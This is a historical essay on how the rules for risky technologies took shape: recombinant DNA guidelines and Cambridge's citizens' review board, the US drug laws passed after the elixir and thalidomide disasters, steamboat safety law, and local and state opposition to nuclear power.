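The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, which used bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside if they escaped. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out the levels.

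| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict barriers, including safety cabinets and air pressure below that of the surrounding building |
| P4 | An isolated facility designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | An ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K12, with suitable plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened version whose foreign DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions at most once in 100 million cases |
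| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and other relevant environments |

If a billion EK2 bacteria escaped, no more than about ten should keep the foreign DNA alive. By January 1977 NIH had certified only three EK2 combinations and no EK3 ones. It also ruled out, for the time being, some experiments at any level, including copying snake venom genes and releasing modified organisms into the environment.

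NIH could withdraw a scientist's grant for breaking these rules, but it had no such power over private companies. Even in universities, it relied on others to report problems. When a Harvard researcher allegedly worked above his laboratory's containment level, NIH learned of it from a local citizen. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, later reports found that he had essentially followed the guidelines but had never obtained approval.

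Public protest affected when NIH released the guidelines, but not its decision to write them, which followed a 1974 request from Berg's committee. Officials knew that environmental law might require them to study the guidelines' effects before releasing them, which could take years. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH refused to wait, partly because scientists were losing patience with the voluntary pause and partly because critics in several communities were threatening to seek local rules or bans. His account is good evidence of officials' reasons because he thought the public reaction had been excessive and so had little motive to credit the critics.

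### A citizens' board in Cambridge

Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research had already caused a dispute in Cambridge. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the evening NIH released its guidelines. He told the audience that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake", as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology. A federal statute covered reactor safety, but none covered genetic research, so the city was free to act.

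After a second crowded hearing on 7 July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by four months. It also asked the city manager to appoint a review board.

Some residents wanted supporters, opponents and neutral citizens on the board, and others wanted scientists. The city manager rejected both ideas in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought partisans would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members, and that it would be hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already taken sides. He chose nine residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nurse. The health commissioner chaired the board and one member was an infectious disease doctor, but none of them did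 recombinant DNA research.

The board met twice a week for about four months and ran itself like a jury, as Cambridge Day describes it. Scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained their plans, and opponents argued against them. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It unanimously agreed that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a colleague who supported it, both praised the board's work.

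The council passed the ordinance 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977. Vellucci voted for it, although he had wanted a ban. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Anyone who broke the rules faced a small fine of $200 a day and the more serious threat that the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

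The city's additions were modest. Every P3 experiment had to use at least an EK2 system, and the city banned any experiment that NIH considered too dangerous for that combination. Laboratories had to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in workers' intestines and to report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee needed a member from the community.

Without the hearings, NIH-funded laboratories in Cambridge would still have followed most of these rules as a condition of their grants. The city added legal penalties, some extra precautions and coverage of private firms. The process also caused a seven-month delay. Workers in one Harvard laboratory said the ban had kept them from making a discovery before researchers in California did in spring 1977. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also debated local rules.

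### Twelve bills and no statute

Many in Washington wanted to make the guidelines binding on private companies. NRDC and EDF, the two environmental groups that had fought pesticides in court, petitioned for rules that covered these companies. An existing law let the secretary of health, education and welfare issue regulations to stop the spread of disease, but department lawyers doubted that it covered genetic research. It also allowed the secretary to act without requiring it, so a lawsuit like the one over DDT would have been harder to win.

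That left new legislation, and members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced 12 bills. Kennedy's version would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with six seats reserved for people who had never worked in biological research. The House bill, sponsored by Paul Rogers of Florida, left regulation to the secretary, advised by a committee. Sullivan described both bills in *Legislating the Laboratories* in the summer of 1977.

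Scientists organised quickly against the bills. At two research conferences in New Hampshire that summer, 277 participants signed protests. One protest came from specialists in nucleic acids, whose field's conference had sent the first warning in 1973. Other opponents compared the bills to the Soviet government's destruction of genetics under Stalin. Sullivan questioned this comparison, because Congress was trying to decide what was safe, not what was true. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports the biologist Harlyn Halvorson's objection that Kennedy's local committees would give "too much authority to lay people". The lay board in Cambridge had already approved the research unanimously.

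Some lobbyists wanted a federal law. Harvard supported one on the condition that it prevented cities from adding stricter rules. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the House bill's preemption clause, Harvard withdrew its support. A later version restored the clause, and a congressional aide called it "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win*. Maxine Singer, who had co-signed the 1973 letter, also warned that local regulation would bring complications, and she wanted the guidelines to cover all research, according to *Letter from Maxine Singer to Milton P. Gordon*.

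The new House bill was much more modest than the 1977 bills. It would have lasted only two years and set a civil fine of $5,000, whereas the earlier bills had allowed fines of $10,000 a day or as much as $50,000. Cities could have set stricter rules than the federal ones only when necessary to protect health or the environment. A House committee approved the bill in March 1978 (Chira, *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*).

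Kennedy defended the right of local governments to be stricter, and his bill had no preemption clause. Environmental groups also opposed preemption. A White House adviser said that Cambridge had found a "liveable compromise" and that the administration would hate to override it. The ordinance's success therefore gave universities a reason to want a federal law that preempted local rules, and gave their opponents a reason to reject it. Congress found no compromise like the 1972 pesticide law, which put the federal government in charge of labels and let states limit use. By June 1978 aides were saying that Kennedy might withdraw his bill, and Congress never passed a recombinant DNA law.

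People involved at the time disagreed about why legislation failed. Fredrickson thought that legislators had lost interest after scientists' strong appeals. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee paper, Zimmerman blamed misunderstandings among scientists and many amendments about minor procedural details. He insisted that nobody had proposed safety standards other than the NIH guidelines. Zimmerman was promoting the new bill, so he had reason to play down objections to its substance, but the sequence of events supports part of his account. The House bill survived the protests of 1977 and emerged from committee the following spring in a weaker form. That June, it was still waiting for a vote in the full House, and the two chambers disagreed over preemption. No accident had occurred to make a decision urgent, and the research was starting to look less dangerous.

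### Lower risk and looser rules

The most influential new evidence concerned K12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. About 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K12 into a cause of epidemics. They heard about tests in human volunteers that supported the view that K12 could not establish itself outside the laboratory. In an earlier test that Singer described, someone swallowed 100 billion particles of a virus used to carry genes, and researchers found none in the person's faeces. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had also bred a weakened K12 strain that could multiply only in special laboratory conditions.

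This answered the fear that had dominated Asilomar, but only for one organism. NIH had to call more expert meetings on animal viruses and plant diseases. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, objected that the agency was relaxing its rules without a programme to measure how dangerous the experiments were. NIH had planned one direct study, known as Rowe-Martin after its leaders. Opponents of the research sued to block it, but a court refused to do so in March 1978.

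The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and lowered the containment levels for others. In return, critics got more public members on the advisory committee, and the power to appoint them moved from NIH to the secretary. He also told the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private companies. This met part of the demand for a law without going through Congress.

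NIH's advisory committee began revising the rules in January 1977, a month before the first bill. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth accused NIH of softening the rules before Congress could make them binding, but the dates don't support this as an account of how the revision began. The prospect of legislation may still have hurried the revision, since King reported that Fredrickson had told a meeting he wanted the changes approved before any law took effect.

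### Did self-regulation work?

The favourable reading of Asilomar is that scientists noticed a possible danger early, stopped, learned more and then relaxed their precautions. Fredrickson held this view and thought scientists should be just as cautious at first about the next uncertain risk. The pause wasn't a mistake just because the danger turned out to be small, since nobody had the Falmouth evidence in 1974. Fredrickson did concede that the people who wrote the guidelines should have consulted more experts on infection. Those experts might have recognised sooner that K12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

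Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar who sat on the Cambridge board, and the historian Susan Wright have argued that scientists kept control by narrowing the question to how to contain a bacterium, which biologists could claim to be best able to answer. Weapons, profit and the purposes of the research received much less attention. Profit soon became a more pressing issue, and by 1978 Wald was complaining that some pioneers of the technique sat on the boards of companies that hoped to exploit it.

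The Cambridge board's experience partly supports both readings. Its nine members, residents with no stake in the research, heard from both sides and reached a view on safety close to NIH's, so the scientists do not seem to have hidden a serious danger. But the city manager had asked the board only whether P3 experiments might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could reach a unanimous answer partly because it did not have to decide who should profit from the research or whether some of it was worth doing.

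*City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council revived the board in November 1980, after calls for strict rules on manufacturing with recombinant DNA. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which *Issues in Science and Technology* attributes partly to the trust that public participation had built. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but the ordinance clearly did not keep them away.

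## Is a disaster enough, or majority support?

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, and no accident forced it to decide. Many accounts of regulation would attribute such an outcome to the lack of a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, notes that scholars now commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this account, a dramatic event reveals the harm an unrestrained market can do, the public protests, and politicians respond with a law.

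Two American drug laws followed soon after disasters, but each time a bill was already before Congress when the harm became news, and the history of that bill explains much of what the law contained. A poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937, and Congress passed a new law in 1938. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and Congress passed another law within three months.

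### A bill that few people had heard of

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials act against adulterated or mislabelled products once they were on sale. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind it, expected offenders to correct violations once his staff found and explained them, according to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*. Many offenders did not. One company sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a diabetes treatment. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The government prosecuted the producer under a 1912 amendment covering fraudulent claims, but lost.

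In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, organised a group to write a new food and drug law. Most of its members worked for the Department of Agriculture, which then included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced their bill that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* recounts that Congress took five years and a day to finish work on it. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the bill, described himself as a biased judge of its history.

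The bill's opponents had companies in almost every congressional district and the sympathy of newspapers and magazines, which feared losing advertising. The New York Times apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Roosevelt sent Congress one message supporting the bill but never made it a priority. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

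The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibit of dangerous and fraudulent products that the old law did not cover. A columnist called it the "Chamber of Horrors", and angry attacks from the industries helped publicise it. National women's organisations gave the bill its steadiest support and worked harder as amendments weakened it. But Consumers Research, the most militant consumer group, condemned the bill as inadequate and demanded that Copeland step down as chairman of the hearings because he gave health talks on a radio programme that advertised yeast. Cavers thought its attacks discouraged liberal groups that might have helped prevent worse amendments.

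Meanwhile the bill's supporters kept losing votes. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for an amendment restricting the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once. Such seizures cleared a product from shops quickly but forced its maker to defend it in several courts. The amendment allowed only one seizure until the FDA won its case, unless the product was imminently dangerous. A seller of useless influenza remedies could therefore have kept trading until an epidemic was over.

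A quarrel between two agencies killed the bill in 1936. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already policed advertising and did not want to share the work with the FDA. Makers of patent medicines preferred the FTC's usual penalty for a false advertisement, which was an order to stop. Sam Rayburn, the House majority leader, said that in 23 years he had never seen anyone lobby harder than the FTC's members. The House sided with the FTC, 190 to 70. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

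### What the elixir deaths added

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and fragrance. Animal tests or a search of the published research would have shown that the solvent could kill. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*.

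The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons on the market, but its only legal ground for doing so was mislabelling, because selling an untested poison as medicine was otherwise lawful. Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which properly means a solution in alcohol, but it contained no alcohol.

Cavers conceded that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills. Those bills would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but only after people had started taking it. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky therefore proposed requiring companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. The House committee added Chapman's version to the stalled bill. This became the most important drug provision of the 1938 Act, though the drafters had left it out in 1933. Their task was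 to revise the old law within its existing administrative framework, and Cavers later concluded that a licensing system would not have been politically feasible.

The deaths did much less for the rest of the bill. In March 1938 Congress gave the FTC the power over food and drug advertising that the agency had lobbied for. Apple growers, who sprayed their trees with lead and arsenic, feared strict, enforceable limits on the residue. At their urging, the House committee then added a clause that let companies challenge any new regulation in any of more than eighty district courts, and a single ruling against the government could have stopped enforcement nationwide. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, said it would be better to keep the old law. The House passed the bill with this clause on 1 June, about eight months after the elixir deaths. Negotiators from the two chambers later softened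 the clause, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

Congress would probably have passed some food and drug law without the elixir deaths. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, and *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballent, 1981) says the tragedy "hastened final enactment". Cavers also thought there was seldom reason to doubt that a law would pass. Food and drug companies had spent years building goodwill through advertising, and they worried that defeating the bill outright would make customers wonder what they had to hide, so they sought a weak law that looked adequate. Without the deaths, they might well have got one that let companies keep selling untested drugs.

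### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. His draft bill would have denied a patent to a modified drug unless it worked significantly better than the original. It would also have let any company make a patented drug after three years if it paid royalties, according to MDedge. Proof that drugs worked became an issue almost by accident, when a former drug executive testifying about misleading advertisements remarked that some of the products were useless anyway.

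Kefauver introduced his main bill in April 1961. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the Kennedy administration gave it little attention. Wilbur Cohen, who managed health legislation for the administration, called it "problem number 37", well behind schools and health insurance for the elderly. He said this in an interview eleven years after the events (National Library of Medicine, *Wilbur J. Cohen*, 1974), and he was unsure of some dates.

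In early 1962 a Senate subcommittee removed most of the patent provisions. Cohen recalled that Kennedy told him to work out a compromise with Kefauver on patents. He declined without a direct order, because an agreement with Kefauver would not win over a single opponent. Instead he negotiated with the opponents, in a room next to the office of James Eastland, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The key negotiators there were a lawyer for the drug companies and the committee's Republican counsel. Nobody represented Kefauver, whose staff had a reputation for refusing to compromise. Cohen defended the arrangement as practical, saying that if he had bargained only with the senators, they would have left to consult the industry and come back the next day.

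By June, Kefauver had lost most of his price controls and was losing control of the bill. He had held public hearings for more than two years and produced a great deal of evidence about prices, but he did not have the votes.

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 and later in more than 40 countries. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than science and sent the application back. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency did not act within 60 days, so she had to keep finding the application incomplete. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. She then learned that the drug could damage nerves and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Late in 1961, doctors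 in Germany and Australia linked it to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Kelsey could refuse approval only because Congress had added the safety clause after the elixir deaths.

The story attracted little notice in the United States at first. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen the affected babies in Europe, told the FDA and then Congress about them in spring 1962, and a few short news reports followed. Kefauver's staff then gave the Washington Post the story of Kelsey's refusal, according to FDA historian John Swann in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The Post ran it on the front page on 15 July, under the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market", as Capital & Main recounts. Kefauver later said that his bill had been losing momentum.

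This sequence does not match Birkland's description of focusing events, in which the public and officials learn of a harm at the same time. American officials had known about thalidomide for months, and Senator Kefauver's staff helped decide when the public would hear of it. Because the staff worked inside government, their leak was an attempt to create public pressure rather than an example of it.

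They succeeded partly because the drug turned out to have reached more Americans than the headline implied. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company, while its application was pending, had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, supposedly for research, and that the doctors had passed them to about 20,000 patients. In August Kennedy warned Americans that the drug might still be in their medicine cabinets. Still, most of the harm that led Congress to act had occurred in other countries. Swann counts about 17 affected births in the United States, some of them from tablets that parents had brought from abroad, against 8,000 to 10,000 worldwide.

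### A poor fit between the harm and the law

Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. They required companies to show that a new drug was both safe and effective. In practice this came to mean controlled clinical trials, in which researchers compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. The law also tightened supervision of drug research and required patients' informed consent. It moved regulation of prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA, which gave the FDA part of the power Congress had refused it in 1938.

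Some of these provisions addressed what had happened with thalidomide. Stricter supervision might have stopped a company from handing out millions of tablets in the name of research. But the main requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug appeared to be a good sedative. The existing safety rule had already kept it off. Congress required proof of effectiveness because Kefauver had a bill that contained it.

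Congress did not restore most of his price provisions. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, describes the result as a rigorous but costly system of trials without most of the measures for price competition. Thalidomide had made people afraid of unsafe drugs, but it gave senators no new reason to challenge the industry over patents. A reformer who waits for a disaster may therefore get only the part of the bill that seems to address it.

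The case for thalidomide's influence is stronger than that for the elixir's. Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Cohen, judged that there would probably have been no law at all without thalidomide. The negotiations in Eastland's office suggest that a weak bill might still have left the committee, but it would then have had to pass both chambers despite a hostile industry, a preoccupied administration and an unaware public.

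### Disasters that settled less

Steamboat regulation shows how little a law can specify when Congress acts quickly without a worked-out standard. In April 1838, the boilers of the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that year. It required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and it required "suitable" lifeboats without specifying how many. Inspectors in different places applied different standards, and boats kept exploding.

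In 1852, a month after another fatal wreck, Congress added requirements for pressure tests, approved boiler materials and licensed engineers, but still left enforcement largely to local officials. It didn't create a national inspection service with the power to make detailed rules until 1871, six years after the Sultana exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Three disasters had each made steamboats a national issue, but Congress took 33 years to get from its first vague statute to a system that could enforce a uniform standard.

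A scandal can also lead to reforms weaker than a new law. In 1964 the public learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. AI Impacts lists hearings, lawsuits and new review committees at research hospitals as the results, but no new law. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after two more studies were exposed. Researchers at the Willowbrook school had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis, and researchers in the Tuskegee study had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Act led to compulsory review boards at institutions that received federal money. The hospital committees of the 1960s gave Congress a model, so the 1964 scandal may have had more effect than its immediate results suggest.

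### Why most people can agree and still lose

The proposal to require background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows has nearly all the political advantages that the drug bills lacked. It is easy to understand, mass shootings repeatedly bring it back into the news, and large majorities of voters in both parties support it. Yet it keeps failing in Congress, whereas the 1938 drug bill passed even though most of the public did not know it existed.

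Part of the explanation is salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes. Suppose 80% of a state's voters favour a stricter rule and 20% oppose it. If one supporter in fifty and one opponent in five would vote against a senator who took the other side, the senator would lose 1.6% of the electorate by opposing the rule and 4% by supporting it. The senator is therefore safer opposing the rule, even if polls showing 80% support are accurate.

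Senate procedure adds to the difficulty. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a determined minority needs to persuade only 41 to block a proposal that most senators support. Because each state has two senators whatever its population, those 41 can represent well under half of the country. The 1966 car safety bill didn't face this problem, because no senator voted against it once the industry had stopped resisting a law.

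The drug companies and the gun lobby also had different reasons to fear the public. Food and drug companies sold their products to the same people the law would protect, so a reputation for blocking safety could reduce their sales. This gave them a reason to accept some law even before the elixir deaths of 1937, and a stronger one afterwards. The National Rifle Association depends on members who mostly want it to resist new restrictions, so it satisfies them when it defeats a popular bill after a shooting.

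A disaster can get legislators to look at a neglected bill, and in 1938 one also showed them a gap that the drafters had missed. But a disaster cannot make it politically risky for opponents to block a bill when their own supporters want it blocked.

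## What can pressure achieve when the national legislature does not act?

Campaigners who cannot win a vote in the national legislature can still fight individual projects and products elsewhere. Opponents of nuclear power in the United States did this from the 1960s through licensing hearings, lawsuits, state laws and ballot measures. Opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe did it in the 1990s by pressuring supermarkets and national governments. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, and European farmers grow almost no modified crops, though neither Congress nor the European Union ever imposed a ban. Public pressure explains much more of the European result than of the American one.

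### Getting into the hearing room

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A utility needed an AEC permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. A 1954 law let people with an interest in a case become "intervenors", who could raise objections and present witnesses at the hearing.

Some opponents stopped a project without needing a hearing. In 1958 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced plans for a reactor at Bodega Bay, a fishing village near California's San Andreas fault. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) describes a coalition of ranchers, students, musicians and former communists that grew from about a dozen people to nearly 2,000. The company abandoned the project in 1964.

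The hearings were much harder to win. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* examined applications to build 116 reactors between 1966 and 1974. Taking full part in a case could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. One group filed 223 objections to a Duke Power plant, and the licensing board agreed to hear roughly a dozen. Intervenors raised the risk of major accidents in 18 cases, and each time the board ruled that the issue was too general for a hearing on one plant. Cohen concluded that intervenors had a negligible effect on the design of the plants they challenged.

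However, cases that raised the issue of accident risks took about 11 months longer than comparable ones. Procedural manoeuvres had no such effect, so Cohen attributed most delays to the regulators' own doubts about safety. By one official estimate, each month of delay added about a third of one percent to a plant's construction cost, so 11 months would have added nearly 4%. Other estimates were about twice as high. The added cost was seldom enough on its own to make a utility abandon a reactor.

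### Calvert Cliffs and the power to delay

Opponents of nuclear plants gained more from a general environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of a project's environmental effects and the alternatives to it. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff agreed to write these statements, but its hearing boards would ignore them unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental objection.

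Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 they won in the appeals court that had opened the DDT cases to environmental groups. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The judges thought it unrealistic to expect an intervenor with enough information, energy and money to always turn up and correct the staff's mistakes, and they required the boards to consider environmental harm themselves.

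The court would enforce the procedure strictly, but it said judges could probably overturn the final decision only if it was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. The AEC could therefore still license a plant that damaged the environment, as long as it had properly considered the damage. The Calvert Cliffs plant later opened.

The ruling had more effect on other plants, because the AEC now had to review every reactor that was operating, under construction or awaiting a permit. Utilities that applied for a construction permit in 1966 waited 13 months on average, while those that applied in 1970 waited almost 38. In a statement quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, the AEC blamed the longer wait on Calvert Cliffs, a surge in applications, new environmental laws and more interventions. In 1972 Congress allowed the AEC,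 for about a year, to issue temporary operating licences without the full review.

Opponents of nuclear plants gained bargaining power by delaying them. Reactors discharged warm water that could harm fish, and utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers. The AEC said it had no authority over the problem, but by 1971 most plants built or planned on inland waterways had cooling systems. Utilities had found that lawsuits, postponements and lost public esteem did them more harm than the expense of the towers, according to *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

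### Outsiders and technical standards

Pressure also changed some technical standards, though not always where the danger was greatest. In 1969 Minnesota limited a new plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed, but federal courts struck down the limit. In the autumn of 1969, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, claimed that the permitted dose could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation specialists thought this greatly exaggerated the risk, because nobody outside a plant's boundary would receive anything like that dose. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed design targets that would cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. According to the NRC history, the AEC did this partly to reassure the public and undercut its critics.

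A core meltdown was a much more serious danger. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, emergency systems had to flood the reactor core before it melted. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The test equipment differed in important ways from a real reactor, but the AEC had not expected this result. It tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that supervised it, while it rushed out interim rules.

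The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publicised the problem, and the AEC agreed to hold hearings, which lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim rules, but the final rule made only small, though important, changes to them. The critics had forced the agency to examine the question in public, but the agency still wrote the standard.

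### What Californians rejected and what they got

Opponents of nuclear power in California put Proposition 15 on the ballot. It would have stopped new construction after a year and cut existing plants to 60% of their licensed power unless accident victims were guaranteed full compensation. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut power by 10% a year unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that safety and waste systems worked.

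On 8 June 1976 California voters rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. Its opponents had raised $1.5 million by early May, with help from utilities in other states, and had warned of higher bills and lost jobs. Pacific Gas and Electric's *California's Proposition 15* concluded that voters had found the measure too drastic. The company had campaigned against it, but its explanation is plausible because the measure threatened plants that Californians already relied on.

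The legislature had held its own hearings on Proposition 15 and, shortly before the vote, passed three milder laws. One barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The timing suggests that legislators were offering voters a moderate alternative, and they would probably not have acted that year without the threat of Proposition 15. Campaigners lost the vote by two to one, but the federal government has never opened a permanent repository for high-level waste, so the seemingly temporary condition gave them a binding halt to new plants.

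Utilities sued, arguing that federal law preempted the halt. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the halt in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). It held that the federal government had complete control over radiation safety but that states could still decide economic questions, such as whether they needed a new power station and what kind to build. California said it feared being left with expensive plants that might have to shut down because there was nowhere to put their waste. The Court accepted this as the law's purpose, although public concern about safety had helped put the issue on the ballot. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the unanimous result surprised many observers.

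The ruling let states refuse a reactor but left safety requirements to federal regulators. Californians worried about a reactor's cooling system could ask the state to block the plant on grounds of cost, but the state could not make the utility improve the system.

### Three Mile Island and the cancelled reactors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

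The accident changed safety standards quickly. The NRC tightened operator training and testing, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant. But the agency resumed licensing after a pause, and in the 1980s it granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

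American utilities eventually cancelled about half the reactors they had proposed. Piazza and Perretti list protest among the causes, along with public opinion, regulation, rising costs, inflation, a slowing economy and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The dates help separate these causes. Cohen shows that applications for new reactors fell from 40 in 1974 to nine in 1975, four in 1976 and one in 1977. Three Mile Island came too late to explain this drop, as did most of the mass protest, which grew mainly after 1975 and peaked in 1979.

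Weak demand fits the dates better. A reactor took ten to twelve years to plan and build, so a utility had to predict how much electricity its customers would want a decade later. After the 1973 oil embargo, those predictions failed. In New York State, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that energy conservation might make a proposed reactor, Nine Mile Point 2, unnecessary. The licensing board ruled for the utility, but the utility soon postponed the plant for a year because demand had unexpectedly fallen.

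Nuclear plants also became much more expensive to build. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960, cost about $39 million, or roughly $220,000 per megawatt of capacity. Seabrook in New Hampshire, licensed in 1990 after years of demonstrations and legal challenges, cost more than $6 billion, or over $5 million per megawatt. General prices rose only about fourfold in those thirty years. Opponents added to the increase by causing delays, but high interest rates, more complicated designs and the rules that followed Three Mile Island also raised costs.

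Piazza and Perretti found that protests increased after a utility cancelled a reactor, because the victory encouraged activists to continue. Comparing places with many protests and places with few would therefore not show how much protest contributed to cancellations. Sanders, Dann and colleagues estimate in *Does Protest Turnout Affect Regulatory Policy?* that each additional protester was associated with about $220 more for the NRC's budget over two years. Even if protest caused that increase, the larger budget would not show that safety standards became stricter.

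Protest had clearer effects at particular sites. New York State refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the island in time. The NRC could not force the state to cooperate, and Shoreham's owner eventually agreed not to operate the plant in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border. In 1988 the NRC changed its rule to assume that state officials would help in a real emergency, and then licensed the plant. A state's power to block a plant therefore depended partly on whether federal regulators chose to license it without the state's cooperation.

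Without the protests, utilities would probably have cancelled most of the same reactors, because they had overestimated demand and underestimated costs. Shoreham would probably have run, and some other plants would have opened sooner and more cheaply.

Critics of the movement object that less nuclear power meant more coal, and that coal smoke kills people every year even without accidents. Utilities had turned to reactors in the 1960s partly to avoid the cost of cleaning up coal plants. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 60% of the time produces about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. If coal replaced all of it and caused 20 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is within the range researchers have estimated, about 100 people a year would die because of one missing reactor.

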